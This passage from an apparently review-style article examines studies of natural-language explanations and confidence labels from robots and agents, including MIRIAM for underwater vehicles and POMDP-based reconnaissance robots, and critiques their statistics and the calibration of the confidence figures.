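4. In a connected team, the false record also affects people who had nothing to do with the original typing mistake. One participant accidentally added "eats" to the database as a thing, and this disrupted the agent's translations of reports by teammates.

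The second step is a hypothesis about why people accept errors. Zaroukian and colleagues infer from the accepted errors that some users could not maintain situation awareness with the interface, but they did not measure awareness. Another explanation they offer is that participants did not know the restricted English well enough to recognise a wrong sentence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody used a less accurate agent for comparison. If people checked an agent more carefully when it was right only half the time, that would support the idea that a good record makes them careless.

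The difference between connected and offline teams is also hard to interpret. Zaroukian and colleagues suggest that the live dashboard either made people trust the agent more or distracted them. But false records could spread only between connected phones, so those participants may have seen more of the tidy, second-hand errors. The analysis also treats all the reports as independent, although a few careless people may have supplied many of the accepted errors.

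### Making the check worth doing

Zaroukian and colleagues propose, but did not test, more training, a spell-checker, software that merges similar terms such as "solver" and "silver", and a list of reserved words that users cannot redefine. They point out that people might accept a spell-checker's wrong corrections just as readily. In their poster, they suggest hiding the shared dashboard, but teammates would then probably repeat each other's work. The offline participants submitted about 18 reports each, compared with 13 for the connected ones, probably because they could not see which questions their teammates had already answered.

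The agent could instead ask for confirmation only when a translation is doubtful. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of speech software, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction and frustrate users. In the poster task, the agent could have identified the doubtful cases because every translation that the researchers counted as wrong contained an unfamiliar word or phrase. Participants would then have checked 184 translations instead of 2,482. Rejecting would have been correct every time, so they would have had little chance to get into the habit of accepting. This approach is untested, and it would miss any error that uses only familiar words, such as a language model's invented reason for a robot's behaviour.

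Another option is to show the source data beside the reply. MIRIAM's sentence "The battery level is 62 percent" does not name a vehicle, so an operator might not notice that the software had looked up the wrong one. Adding the vehicle's name would make the mistake visible. For someone who has mistyped a room's name, a list of the real rooms would probably help more than seeing their own sentence again. None of these experiments tested either display, and both would help only if people looked at the extra information.

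### Language models as assistants

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked where people looked while a language model advised them. Thirteen people at Oklahoma State University played a rescue game on a computer, with no robot involved. They moved through a grid of rooms, avoided fire and picked up victims whose health declined with every step. Each person played three 15-minute trials in random order. In two of them, players could press a key to get directions from the model in a chat window.

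With the model's help, players rescued more victims per step and earned more points, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. They spent less time looking at the game and more at the chat. Their pupil size also varied more, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental load or arousal.

The shift away from the game was smaller among the players whom Oveisi and Manjunatha call experts. These players had done better on tests of visual search and of tracking moving objects, but did not necessarily have experience of rescue work. According to the researchers, experts kept checking the advice against the game, while novices relied on it more passively. Eye movements alone cannot establish this, because a player looking at the game may be searching for victims rather than checking advice.

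The key that brought up the advice also revealed the victims' health for five seconds, and players had no other way to see it. Some or all of the improvement may have come from that information, which an ordinary display could have provided. The researchers left testing incorrect advice for future work, so the experiment does not show whether novices would have followed it.

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a test closer to an operator's job. Participants did drone triage with and without an AI assistant. They rated their workload lower with the assistant, and most of their ratings of its reliability and predictability were between 4 and 5 out of 5. These preliminary results cover only workload and opinions of the assistant, so it is unclear whether it helped participants notice more or make fewer mistakes.

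## Answering "why" from an expert's model, with confidence labels

When Hastie and colleagues presented the first MIRIAM prototype, they left explaining the causes of a vehicle's actions for future work. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues described a way to do this in the March 2018 workshop paper *Explain Yourself*, and tested it on specialists later that year in *Explainable Autonomy*. They took the reasons from a person who knew the vehicle well rather than from its control software.

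### From an expert's commentary to a decision tree

The expert watched videos of missions on SeeTrack and said aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it was, which the researchers call the speak-aloud method. They turned the commentary into a decision tree, a branching diagram that leads from a behaviour to the possible reasons for it. The published part starts with a vehicle spiralling up. The upper layer gives brief reasons, such as a GPS fix, and the branches below add detail, such as what the fix is for.

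The method works with any control software because the expert describes what the vehicle does, so nobody has to inspect the code. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues say it could even describe vehicles controlled by complex neural networks. They also argue that it suits an unreliable acoustic link, since MIRIAM can check the tree against whatever data have arrived so far.

They cite a similar use of human commentary in a computer game. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, in which a frog has to get past cars and across floating logs. The team used the comments as a pattern for thousands of artificial sentences, then trained a neural network on those sentences to give reasons for a software player's moves. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process".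 The software learned the game differently from people, so the network gave the reason a person might have had for the same move.

MIRIAM's expert explained the vehicle itself, so the reasons are more likely to be true. But the expert came from the same group as the operators. The workshop paper presents this as an advantage because the explanations should then fit what operators already assume about the vehicle, but this helps only where those assumptions are right. If operators as a group misunderstand why the vehicle surfaces, the expert may put the same misunderstanding into the tree, and operators who ask will get answers that confirm it.

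### "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?"

Suppose an operator types this question while the vehicle is on its way to a survey area called Survey0. Once MIRIAM's parser recognises the question, the program looks up the behaviour in the tree and checks the reasons against the vehicle's current status and mission history. It gives each reason that is still possible a percentage, which it converts into a confidence label: high above 80%, medium from 40% to 80%, and low below 40%. The researchers chose these limits in consultation with the expert.

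In the published example, two possible reasons remain, both labelled medium confidence. The vehicle may be getting a GPS fix before the survey, to get better data, or moving to the safe depth of five metres. MIRIAM then reports, without being asked, that the vehicle has reached Survey0. When the operator asks again, only the GPS fix remains, now labelled high confidence.

The papers do not specify which check was decisive. It was presumably the vehicle's arrival, because a fix at the start of a survey becomes much more likely once the vehicle has reached the survey area. The operator could have drawn the same conclusion from the arrival message, but only if they knew that this vehicle takes a fix before it surveys.

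### Where the percentage comes from

Neither of the 2018 papers gives the formula. The workshop paper calls the number a probability, and the later one calls it a confidence value based on the information available at that point in the mission. The number could be the expert's estimate, the share of a reason's conditions that the data meet, or the proportion of past missions in which that reason turned out to be true. An operator should interpret each of these differently. For example, a reason with three of its four conditions met is not necessarily true 75% of the time.

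The researchers do not report checking the labels against the vehicle's actual reasons, so nobody can tell whether MIRIAM's confidence is calibrated. They could check this fairly simply in simulation by asking "why" at many points in many missions, looking up the true reason in the control software's records, and counting how often the reasons labelled "high" were correct. If the labels are calibrated, that figure should be above 80%.

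The medium label is also very broad. If two reasons can't both be true and the percentages are ordinary probabilities, two medium labels mean that each reason has a 40% to 60% chance. A single reason labelled medium might have an 80% chance. An operator could reasonably prepare for a GPS fix at 80% and wait for more data at 40% to 60%, but the label is the same.

Another difficulty arises when one label covers two claims. In a sample chat from the workshop paper, MIRIAM reports high confidence that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix, but when the operator asks why, it reports only medium confidence in the purpose (better survey data). The version tested on specialists puts the fix and its purpose into one sentence with one label. A sentence that makes both claims cannot be more likely to be true than one that mentions only the fix, but the long and short versions always carry the same label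 in the published chats.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had considered using phrases such as "it is likely", as weather forecasters do. Informal feedback from users suggested that such phrases might reduce confidence in the system, so the researchers thought they might be unsuitable for high-risk work. They do not say how many users they asked. The feedback is also a weak reason to avoid these phrases, because lower confidence is the right response to an answer that has a good chance of being wrong. Separate experiments have studied how people interpret such phrases.

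### Soundness and completeness

A designer has to decide how much detail to give about each reason, which Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call soundness, and how many possible reasons to give, which they call completeness. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is less sound than an answer that also mentions the start of the survey and explains that the fix is meant to improve the data. An answer that lists both the fix and the move to a safe depth is more complete than one that gives only the fix.

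The terms come from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which defines them differently. In that paper, an explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). By these definitions, the brief answer about the GPS fix is less complete but still sound, because it leaves something out but contains nothing false.

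Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight song recommendations with explanations on paper. The software chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations described that method, and the least sound replaced it with a single tree that considered only one feature of a song, such as its loudness. Less complete explanations left out parts of the process, including an overview of how it fitted together. The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect things the person said about the software.

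People given explanations that were both sound and complete got three of the top four scores. The group given complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score but also gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one participant could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. Each group had only four or five people, so they treated the study as qualitative, and the ranking of the groups is tentative and worth testing further.

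Three of the four groups also saw, as a percentage, how certain the software was that they would like each song. Only two people mentioned this, once each, and the researchers found no evidence that it improved anyone's mental model. That is slightly discouraging for confidence labels, although ignoring the percentage does a listener no harm. The percentages also showed confidence in the recommendation, whereas MIRIAM's labels show confidence in the explanation.

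### The experiment with 21 specialists

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues recruited 18 men and three women from industry and academia who worked on software for underwater vehicles, some of them as operators. They chose specialists so that everyone would start with a similar mental model and need no training. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of how such vehicles work at 6.2 on average, and their understanding of what the vehicles can do at 6.3.

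In the online experiment, each participant watched three videos of a mission on SeeTrack, with a chat beside it in which an operator questioned MIRIAM. In the first video, the operator asked twice why the vehicle was spiralling down. In the second, the operator asked twice why it was spiralling up, and the most likely reason changed between the two answers. In the third, the operator asked why the vehicle was not doing one of its planned targets.

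The researchers divided the participants into three groups of seven, which differed only in the style of MIRIAM's answers. One group saw several detailed reasons, another saw one detailed reason, and the last saw several brief reasons. When MIRIAM could give only one reason, it gave the one with the highest confidence and broke ties using the expert's order of priority. The researchers left out the fourth combination, one brief reason, because they thought it would omit too much to be useful.

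After each video, participants rated how far the explanations had helped them to understand how the vehicles work and what they were doing. They also rated their satisfaction with the chat and whether the explanations were worth reading. They filled in a trust questionnaire once, at the end. These are the mean scores:

| Measure | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
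|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Average of the two understanding scores | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust in the robot (%) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either alternative on all three measures of understanding. There were no significant differences in satisfaction, trust or whether the explanations were worth reading. The researchers recommend giving operators all the possible reasons, in few words.

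They suggest that specialists found the extra detail redundant or even frustrating. This is plausible, because someone who builds these vehicles does not need to be told that a GPS fix improves survey data. A list of possible reasons may still help such a person. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* points out that an experienced operator can think of several reasons for a change of behaviour, while a novice may not think of any. The list is therefore useful to a specialist because it shows which of the familiar reasons still apply.

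Hastie told Offshore Technology, a trade publication, that expert operators can feel a long explanation wastes their time, while an inexperienced operator may find a short one too opaque to support a decision. This experiment included no inexperienced operators, so it did not test the second claim. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a later Frogger study, gives that claim some support, since it found that people generally preferred detailed reasons when forming a picture of how the software player behaved.

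### One reason that later changes

In the only chat that Chiyah Garcia and colleagues print, the GPS fix is the leading reason throughout, so this example of the change in the second video is hypothetical. Suppose MIRIAM at first puts the move to a safe depth at 50% and the GPS fix at 45%, and new data then raise the GPS fix to 90%.

An operator who sees several reasons first reads that the vehicle could be moving to a safe depth or taking a GPS fix, and then that it is taking a GPS fix, so the second answer narrows down the first. An operator who sees only one reason reads that the vehicle is moving to a safe depth, and a few minutes later that it is taking a GPS fix. MIRIAM has made the same calculation in both cases, but the operator who saw one reason never knew that the fix was a possibility, so the new answer looks like a contradiction. The researchers describe this as the system seemingly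 "changing its mind".

The first answer carried a medium confidence label, which should have warned the operator that another explanation might be true. But the label didn't identify that explanation, so the operator couldn't watch for it. A designer who wants short answers could address this in the second message with a sentence such as "I previously thought it was moving to a safe depth, but it has now reached Survey0." Nobody has tested that wording, but the operator would have an extra line to read only when the reason changed.

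The researchers report that the change affected the single-reason group's ratings more than the others', and suggest that it may also explain that group's lower trust. They give no significance test for the second video alone, so the difference in trust could be due to chance. The single-reason group's ratings of how well they understood the vehicles' workings rose over the session and were the highest of the three groups in the third video. This may mean that single reasons build understanding more slowly or, equally, that one detailed reason is a good answer to a "why not" question. Everyone watched the videos in the same order, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

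### How much weight the result can bear

The published averages combine each participant's answers to all three videos, which gives 21 answers per group from seven people. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so these 21 carry less information than answers from 21 different people would. A significance test that treats the answers as independent will make chance differences look more reliable than they are.

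The researchers do not say which numbers they put into their main test, but they almost certainly treated each person's repeated answers as if they came from different people. The test, Kruskal-Wallis, ranks all the scores and measures how far apart the groups' ranks are. With one score each from 21 people in three equal groups and no ties, its statistic cannot exceed 17.82, which it reaches only when the groups do not overlap at all. The reported statistic for the average understanding score is 17.846. Ties can raise the limit somewhat, but the groups would still have to be almost completely separate, and these groups' means lie less than one standard deviation apart. Averaging each person's answers before running the test would fix the problem, but with only seven people per group, the differences might then stop being significant.

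The follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups were one-tailed, so they tested for a difference in only one direction. This makes statistical significance easier to reach and is appropriate when researchers have predicted the direction in advance. The paper states no such prediction, and the 2013 study would have suggested that the detailed list would perform best.

The comparisons also support the advice to keep reasons short more strongly than the advice to give all of them, although the researchers single out completeness as the factor that consistently matters. The two groups that saw several reasons differed only in the amount of detail, and the brief version was significantly better. Only the comparison between the two groups that saw detailed answers isolates the effect of the number of reasons, and the advantage of several reasons over one fell just short of significance there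 (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.0167).

Participants rated their own understanding, but nobody checked whether they could say why the vehicle was climbing or what it would do next. A specialist may rate a short list highly just because it is easy to read. Robb and colleagues later showed that such checks matter in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, which analysed responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its mission. The participants picked the cause of each failure and rated their confidence, then read the robot's explanation and did both again.

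Some explanations described how the robot had moved, such as that it had set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue, without giving the cause. These made people significantly more confident than a message that only restated the robot's goal, but no better, and if anything slightly worse, at identifying the fault. Explanations that mentioned the circumstances, such as low power, improved both confidence and accuracy. Asking people only how well they understood would not have revealed this difference in accuracy.

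Every group in the 2018 experiment saw confidence labels, so the experiment did not test whether the labels helped. For that, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same reasons without labels. They could then have asked participants what they would do next, because a useful label should make operators more willing to wait when confidence is medium and to act when it is high.

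The experiment had no group without explanations either. The participants agreed that the explanations had helped them, but the experiment did not measure how much they would have understood from SeeTrack alone. Because all the participants were already trained, it also did not test the claim by Hastie and colleagues, in the abstract of a 2018 demonstration paper, that MIRIAM's explanations assist with operator training.

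### A smaller claim, and a proposal

The group later described its results more cautiously. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie write that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models, and that they took measurements before and after the explanations. But participants first rated how well they understood underwater vehicles in general, then rated whether the explanations had helped. The difference between those two ratings doesn't measure improvement, so the experiment can't establish even a marginal one.

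The 2020 paper proposes that a conversational agent could also help assess what an operator believes about a robot. A robot's designers usually have an accurate mental model of it but cannot pass it on directly, so the operator has to work it out from the robot's appearance and behaviour. A remote robot is often just a moving dot on a screen. An agent that talks to the operator during a mission could find out what the operator does and does not know, and correct wrong assumptions as they appear.

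The paper describes this as future work and does not set out a procedure. One approach could start with the questions operators already ask. Someone who asks why the vehicle is not taking a GPS fix evidently expected it to take one. If the rules forbid fixes on that leg, the operator either does not know the rule or has lost track of which leg the vehicle is on, and the agent could ask a short question to find out which. It could also ask the operator to predict the vehicle's next action and compare the answer with what happens. That would measure understanding far better than a rating scale, and it could track how the operator's mental model changes over several missions. The agent would have to ask these questions during quiet stretches, because they would be a nuisance when the operator is busy.

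An agent can only correct an operator reliably if its own account of the robot is right, and that depends on the tree.

### Is the expert's account faithful?

The expert in the speak-aloud sessions saw what an operator sees on SeeTrack and filled in the rest from experience. This probably works well for simple rules. If the software always takes a fix before a survey, an expert who has watched many surveys will know that. But when several rules compete, or when the software acts on a sensor reading that SeeTrack does not display, the expert is more likely to give a reason that fits what is on the screen but had no part in the decision.

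Neither 2018 paper reports checking the tree against the decisions Neptune actually made. The participants could not have exposed an error either, because they had only the display and the chat. They would have given a good rating to an explanation that matched their expectations, whether or not it was true. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model's reasons can likewise be plausible and useful for communication without identifying the source of a decision. An engineer who knows Neptune's code could at least inspect MIRIAM's tree and remove any errors.

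Missing reasons would be harder to find. Suppose the vehicle climbs because of a leak alarm, which did not occur in any of the expert's videos, and it happens to be near Survey0. Of the reasons in MIRIAM's tree, only the GPS fix agrees with the vehicle's position, so the operator might read "GPS fix (high confidence)" during an emergency. The percentage would then express how well the GPS fix compares with the other reasons in the tree, but the operator needs to know how likely it is to be true. The papers do not say whether MIRIAM reserves any probability for causes outside the tree, or what it replies when no reason fits.

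A designer could reserve some probability for an unknown cause and lower every confidence label accordingly. The agent could also show the evidence beside each reason ("the vehicle has reached Survey0, where it normally takes a fix"), so that an operator who has just seen a leak alarm could see that the agent had not taken the alarm into account. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which the system monitors its own behaviour, detects when it cannot explain something new and updates its explanation model.

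The expert's model is likely to miss more reasons over time, because companies keep adding behaviours for new customers and new uses. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, a later collaboration with SeeByte, warns that the explanations then need continual updating, which takes a lot of time and effort. With the speak-aloud method, each update would require new videos and another session with the expert. The later project therefore trained models on data from the vehicle. These models too produced some false explanations, probably because the data left out part of the vehicle's internal state.

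## A reconnaissance robot that states its confidence

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) uses a simulated robot that calculates its stated confidence with the same model it uses to choose its advice. A reader can trace every step from a sensor reading to a percentage, whereas the 2018 papers on MIRIAM do not give the formula behind its confidence labels. The study also let participants act on the robot's advice and recorded whether they chose correctly, which the MIRIAM experiment on explanations did not do.

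In the simulation, a person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone. It then reports the building as safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Anyone who meets a threat without gear dies, and the team has to search the whole town again. Gear gives full protection, but it takes 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, so wearing it everywhere is slow.

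### How the calculation becomes a sentence

The robot's software treats the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of the model.

| Part of the model | In this task | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| State, and the robot's belief about it | Whether the building holds a threat, and how probable that is given the readings so far | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
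| Action | Declaring the building safe or dangerous | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each outcome is after an action | There is a 33% chance of injury without gear. |
| Observation | What a sensor has just reported | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation probabilities | How often a sensor misses a threat or gives a false alarm | The camera software misses gunmen 30% of the time. |
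| Reward | The value of the person's health, of finishing the search and of saving time | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

After each reading, the software updates its belief, which is a probability for each possible state. For each declaration it could make, it works out what would probably happen to the person and how long the search would take, and uses the rewards to weigh those outcomes. It then picks the declaration with the highest expected reward and inserts the current numbers into the matching sentences.

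Programmers write these sentences in advance, as MIRIAM's did, but no expert has to supply the reasons. The explanation is also faithful, because the robot used the number in the sentence to make its decision, but it is incomplete. A confidence figure leaves out the rewards, for example, which can change the advice even when the readings stay the same. If the designers put less weight on the person's health, the robot will declare more doubtful buildings safe.

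### Probably safe, but wear the gear

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that 10% of buildings hold a threat. A sensor sounds an alarm in 80% of the buildings that hold one, and also in 20% of those that don't. In 1,000 buildings, the alarm sounds in 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and in 180 of the 900 safe ones. The chance of a threat after an alarm is therefore:

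0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The alarm has tripled the chance of a threat to about 31%, but the building is still probably safe. Suppose wearing gear carries a penalty of 1 and meeting a threat without it carries a penalty of 10. Going in unprotected then has an expected penalty of about 3.1 (0.31 × 10), while wearing gear always has a penalty of 1. The robot should therefore advise gear even though it is 69% confident that the building is safe. With these penalties, gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of a threat is above 10%.

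A robot's confidence about the state of a building differs from its confidence in a recommendation. The robot is 69% confident that the building is safe, but its recommendation to wear protective gear is much more secure than that figure suggests. Wearing gear would remain the better choice unless meeting a threat without it were less than about 3.25 times as bad as wearing it. The advice is still right even though the gear will prove unnecessary in 69% of such buildings.

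With these numbers, the 2016 template would produce something like "I think the place is dangerous. I am 31% confident about this assessment." A person could easily take that as a reason to leave the gear off. It would be clearer to state the chance of a threat and then, separately, advise wearing the gear because exposure is so much worse than a short delay. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) lists a template that states the probability of dangerous chemicals directly, but the confidence figure in the 2016 experiments refers to "this assessment". The researchers acknowledge in a footnote to the 2016 paper that probability and confidence generally differ and that they used one to approximate the other.

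### The 2016 experiments

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 202. Each person did three missions with one version of the robot. Half the versions were always right, while the rest had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The faulty robot made this error in 16.7% of its assessments.

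In the first round, some robots gave only their assessment, and others added what the chemical sensor and the camera had found. This evidence made people feel they understood the robot better, but it did not significantly improve their decisions or their trust. The researchers realised that the evidence gave people little to act on. For example, someone who worked out that the camera was unreliable still would not know whether there was a gunman inside.

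For the second round, the researchers added the microphone's findings to one version of the robot, such as a friendly or suspicious conversation. Another version gave no evidence, only a percentage for its confidence. These are the averages for people who worked with the faulty robot:

| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
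| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Missions completed (%) | 52.2 | 43.0 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Correct decisions (%) | 71.9 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| Robot's advice followed (%) | 74.2 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 84.6 |

Evidence from three sensors and stated confidence each significantly improved every measure except compliance, the share of the robot's advice that people followed. These explanations therefore seem to have helped people choose which advice to follow, without much changing how often they followed it.

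With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. People followed its advice 93.4% of the time when it gave no explanation and 87.8% of the time when it stated its confidence. This gap may be due to chance, but it is worth testing in a larger study, because any stated confidence below 100% gives people a reason to doubt correct advice.

People gave the faulty robot almost the same trust rating as the perfect one when both stated their confidence (6.15 and 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that people trust a faulty robot more when it helps them spot its errors, because this makes it more useful. Such similar ratings are reasonable if people were rating the robot and its messages together, but badly calibrated if they were judging how often the robot is right.

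A second paper from 2016, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, analyses 140 people and leaves out the two-sensor version. Its averages for people who received no explanation are identical to those in the larger analysis, so it is not an independent replication. The no-explanation group appears to come from the first round, while the people who saw a confidence figure came from the second, so the groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Everyone the researchers excluded for incomplete data had worked with a robot that gave explanations, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more persistent. The differences in mission success are probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

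### When a number is enough

Stated confidence and three-sensor evidence did not differ significantly on any measure. Both could reveal a conflict between the camera and the microphone. If the camera detects no gunman but the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation, someone who sees the evidence can decide to wear protective gear. The software combines the same readings into a lower confidence percentage, so the person doesn't have to weigh them. Two-sensor evidence could not reveal this conflict because it left out the microphone.

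The microphone findings explain the robot's assessment and also add new information about the building. As in Oveisi and Manjunatha's rescue game, an ordinary display of that information might have helped as much as putting it into sentences.

A confidence percentage alone is enough for someone who only needs to decide whether to wear protective gear, but not for someone who has to repair the robot, because it doesn't show which part is faulty. Wang and colleagues were concerned that people who saw only the percentage still felt they understood how the robot made its decisions.

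*Is It My Looks?*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, tested this understanding in a follow-up experiment. It analysed data from 61 students at a US military school, who each did eight missions of 15 buildings. Every robot was wrong about three buildings per mission, so its advice was right 80% of the time. In half the missions, the robot also stated its confidence.

| Measure | No explanation | Stated confidence |
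|---|---|---|
| Robot's advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty parts | 41.4% | 27.5% |

The students felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but they were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. The researchers suggest that students who were not given a percentage had to work out for themselves what was going wrong. None of the robots gave sensor evidence, so the experiment did not test whether evidence would have improved the diagnosis.

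A student who followed all the robot's advice would have been right 80% of the time. When the robot gave no confidence percentage, the students did worse than that, and the averages imply that nearly all the advice they rejected was correct. When it gave one, the averages imply that they caught about two-thirds of its errors and rejected about a tenth of its correct advice.

### Where to draw the line

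In *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined the same experiment decision by decision. In the second mission, the robot declared 14 of the 15 buildings safe. For 11 of these, its confidence was 96% or 97%, and it was right each time. For the other three, its confidence was 63%, and each contained a gunman.

If the robot's confidence had been calibrated, about two of the three buildings at 63% would have been safe. The percentage was still useful, because it was always low when the robot was wrong. According to Pynadath and colleagues, a person could get everything right by ignoring the robot whenever its confidence was below 80%. An operator who has learned such a cut-off can do well with badly calibrated numbers, but someone who takes "63% confident" literally will think the building is probably safe.

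Given the game's penalties, even a literal reading should have led people to wear gear. Gear took 40 seconds in total and an injury added three minutes, so gear saved time on average whenever the chance of a threat was above 22%. When the robot was 63% confident that a building was safe, the chance of a threat was 37%, so "safe" was poor advice under these penalties. The rewards in the robot's model may have differed from the students' penalties. Because the robot also stated the percentage, the students could apply the right penalties themselves.

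Some students seem to have used a cut-off that was too high. In the second mission, six of them ignored the robot whenever its confidence was below 90%. This protected them from all three gunmen, but they also ignored a correct warning given with 86% confidence and walked into a chemical threat without gear. They had apparently treated the percentage as a measure of how far to trust the robot, whether it said "safe" or "dangerous". With these penalties, a person should accept "safe" only when confidence is above about 78%, but should act on "dangerous" even when the chance of danger is just 22%. If the robot always stated the chance of a threat, people would need only one cut-off.

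With practice, more students got all 15 decisions right, from nine in the first mission to between 16 and 19 in each of the last four. Across all the missions, students got every decision right 108 times when the robot stated its confidence and never when it gave no explanation.

### How trust changed over the missions

In the online experiment, people rated their trust in the robot after each of the three missions. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues compared these ratings with the behaviour of the 105 people who had the faulty robot. People who followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission had usually given it a higher trust rating after the previous one.

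Participants who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right, reported the highest trust. Those who followed both reported less trust, even though they had complied more. The correlation between trust and correct decisions grew from 0.26 in the first mission to 0.35 in the second and 0.54 in the third. The correlation between trust and compliance was close to zero in the first mission and only 0.28 in the third.

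The researchers conclude that trust depends on a person's understanding of when the robot is right or wrong. This fits the data, but the correlations combine people who saw different kinds of explanation. Those who saw a helpful explanation made better decisions and trusted the robot more, which would produce a correlation even if better decisions did not raise trust.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, addressed this problem by controlling for the type of robot and for how often people followed its advice. The robot's readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so differences in people's results came from their own choices. People who chose correctly more often still rated the robot as more benevolent, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra correct choice. A trust questionnaire therefore partly measures how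 well the mission went for the respondent. An explanation that improves results may raise trust ratings for that reason alone, which makes it harder to claim that the explanation has calibrated trust.

After the first mission, the military students also rated a robot that looked like a dog lower (3.58) than one that looked like a machine (4.39). From the second mission onwards, the explanations affected their ratings but the robot's appearance did not. An apology with a promise to learn from the mistake had no significant overall effect. The students never saw the robot keep that promise, because they met a new robot in each mission.

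An agent can use people's early behaviour to help predict whom it will have to persuade later. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed three experiments and found that people's early decisions predicted later compliance better than a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust. In one experiment, people who followed the robot's first recommendation followed nearly 12% more of the later ones. But an agent that used this to push for more compliance could do harm, because the best students did not always follow the robot.

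### Would trained operators respond in the same way?

Of the 140 online participants in *Trust Calibration*, only four had worked with an automated squad member and only one was on active military service. The military students were closer to the intended users, but their average age was 19 and only three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. Stated confidence improved decisions in both groups, so the effect does not seem to be limited to online workers.

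It is less clear that the effect would be as large with real robots. The simulated robots made errors in every mission, and people learned immediately whether the advice was right because they then entered the building. They could work out a cut-off within a few missions. An operator can learn little from a robot that makes one mistake in several hundred decisions, and may stop reading the percentage after a long run of correct advice. Trained operators could instead learn the cut-off in simulation before a mission, but this would help only if the real robot's confidence behaved the same way.

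Three students never wore gear. Pynadath and colleagues attribute this to the students minding the wait for the gear more than the penalty for dying in the game. Real soldiers would have better reasons to put it on. They would also have other sources of information, such as a radio report or a view through a window, while the participants had only the robot's messages and what they had learned from earlier buildings.

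### When the robot's model is wrong

A percentage from a POMDP is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Suppose the sensor in the invented example has broken and never sounds, and the robot is in a district where 20% of buildings hold a threat. The software still assumes that the sensor catches 80% of threats, so it treats silence as evidence of safety and puts the chance of a threat at about 6%. The true chance is still 20%, because silence from a broken sensor carries no information. The robot will state 94% confidence that the building is safe and advise against gear, although gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of a threat is above 10%.

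In the experiments, the microphone guarded against this kind of error. The robot's confidence fell when the microphone contradicted the camera, which people could take as a warning. If both sensors had missed a gunman, the robot would presumably have stated about the same 96% or 97% confidence as it did for a safe building. The results therefore show a benefit from stated confidence only in cases where a second sensor exposes the fault.

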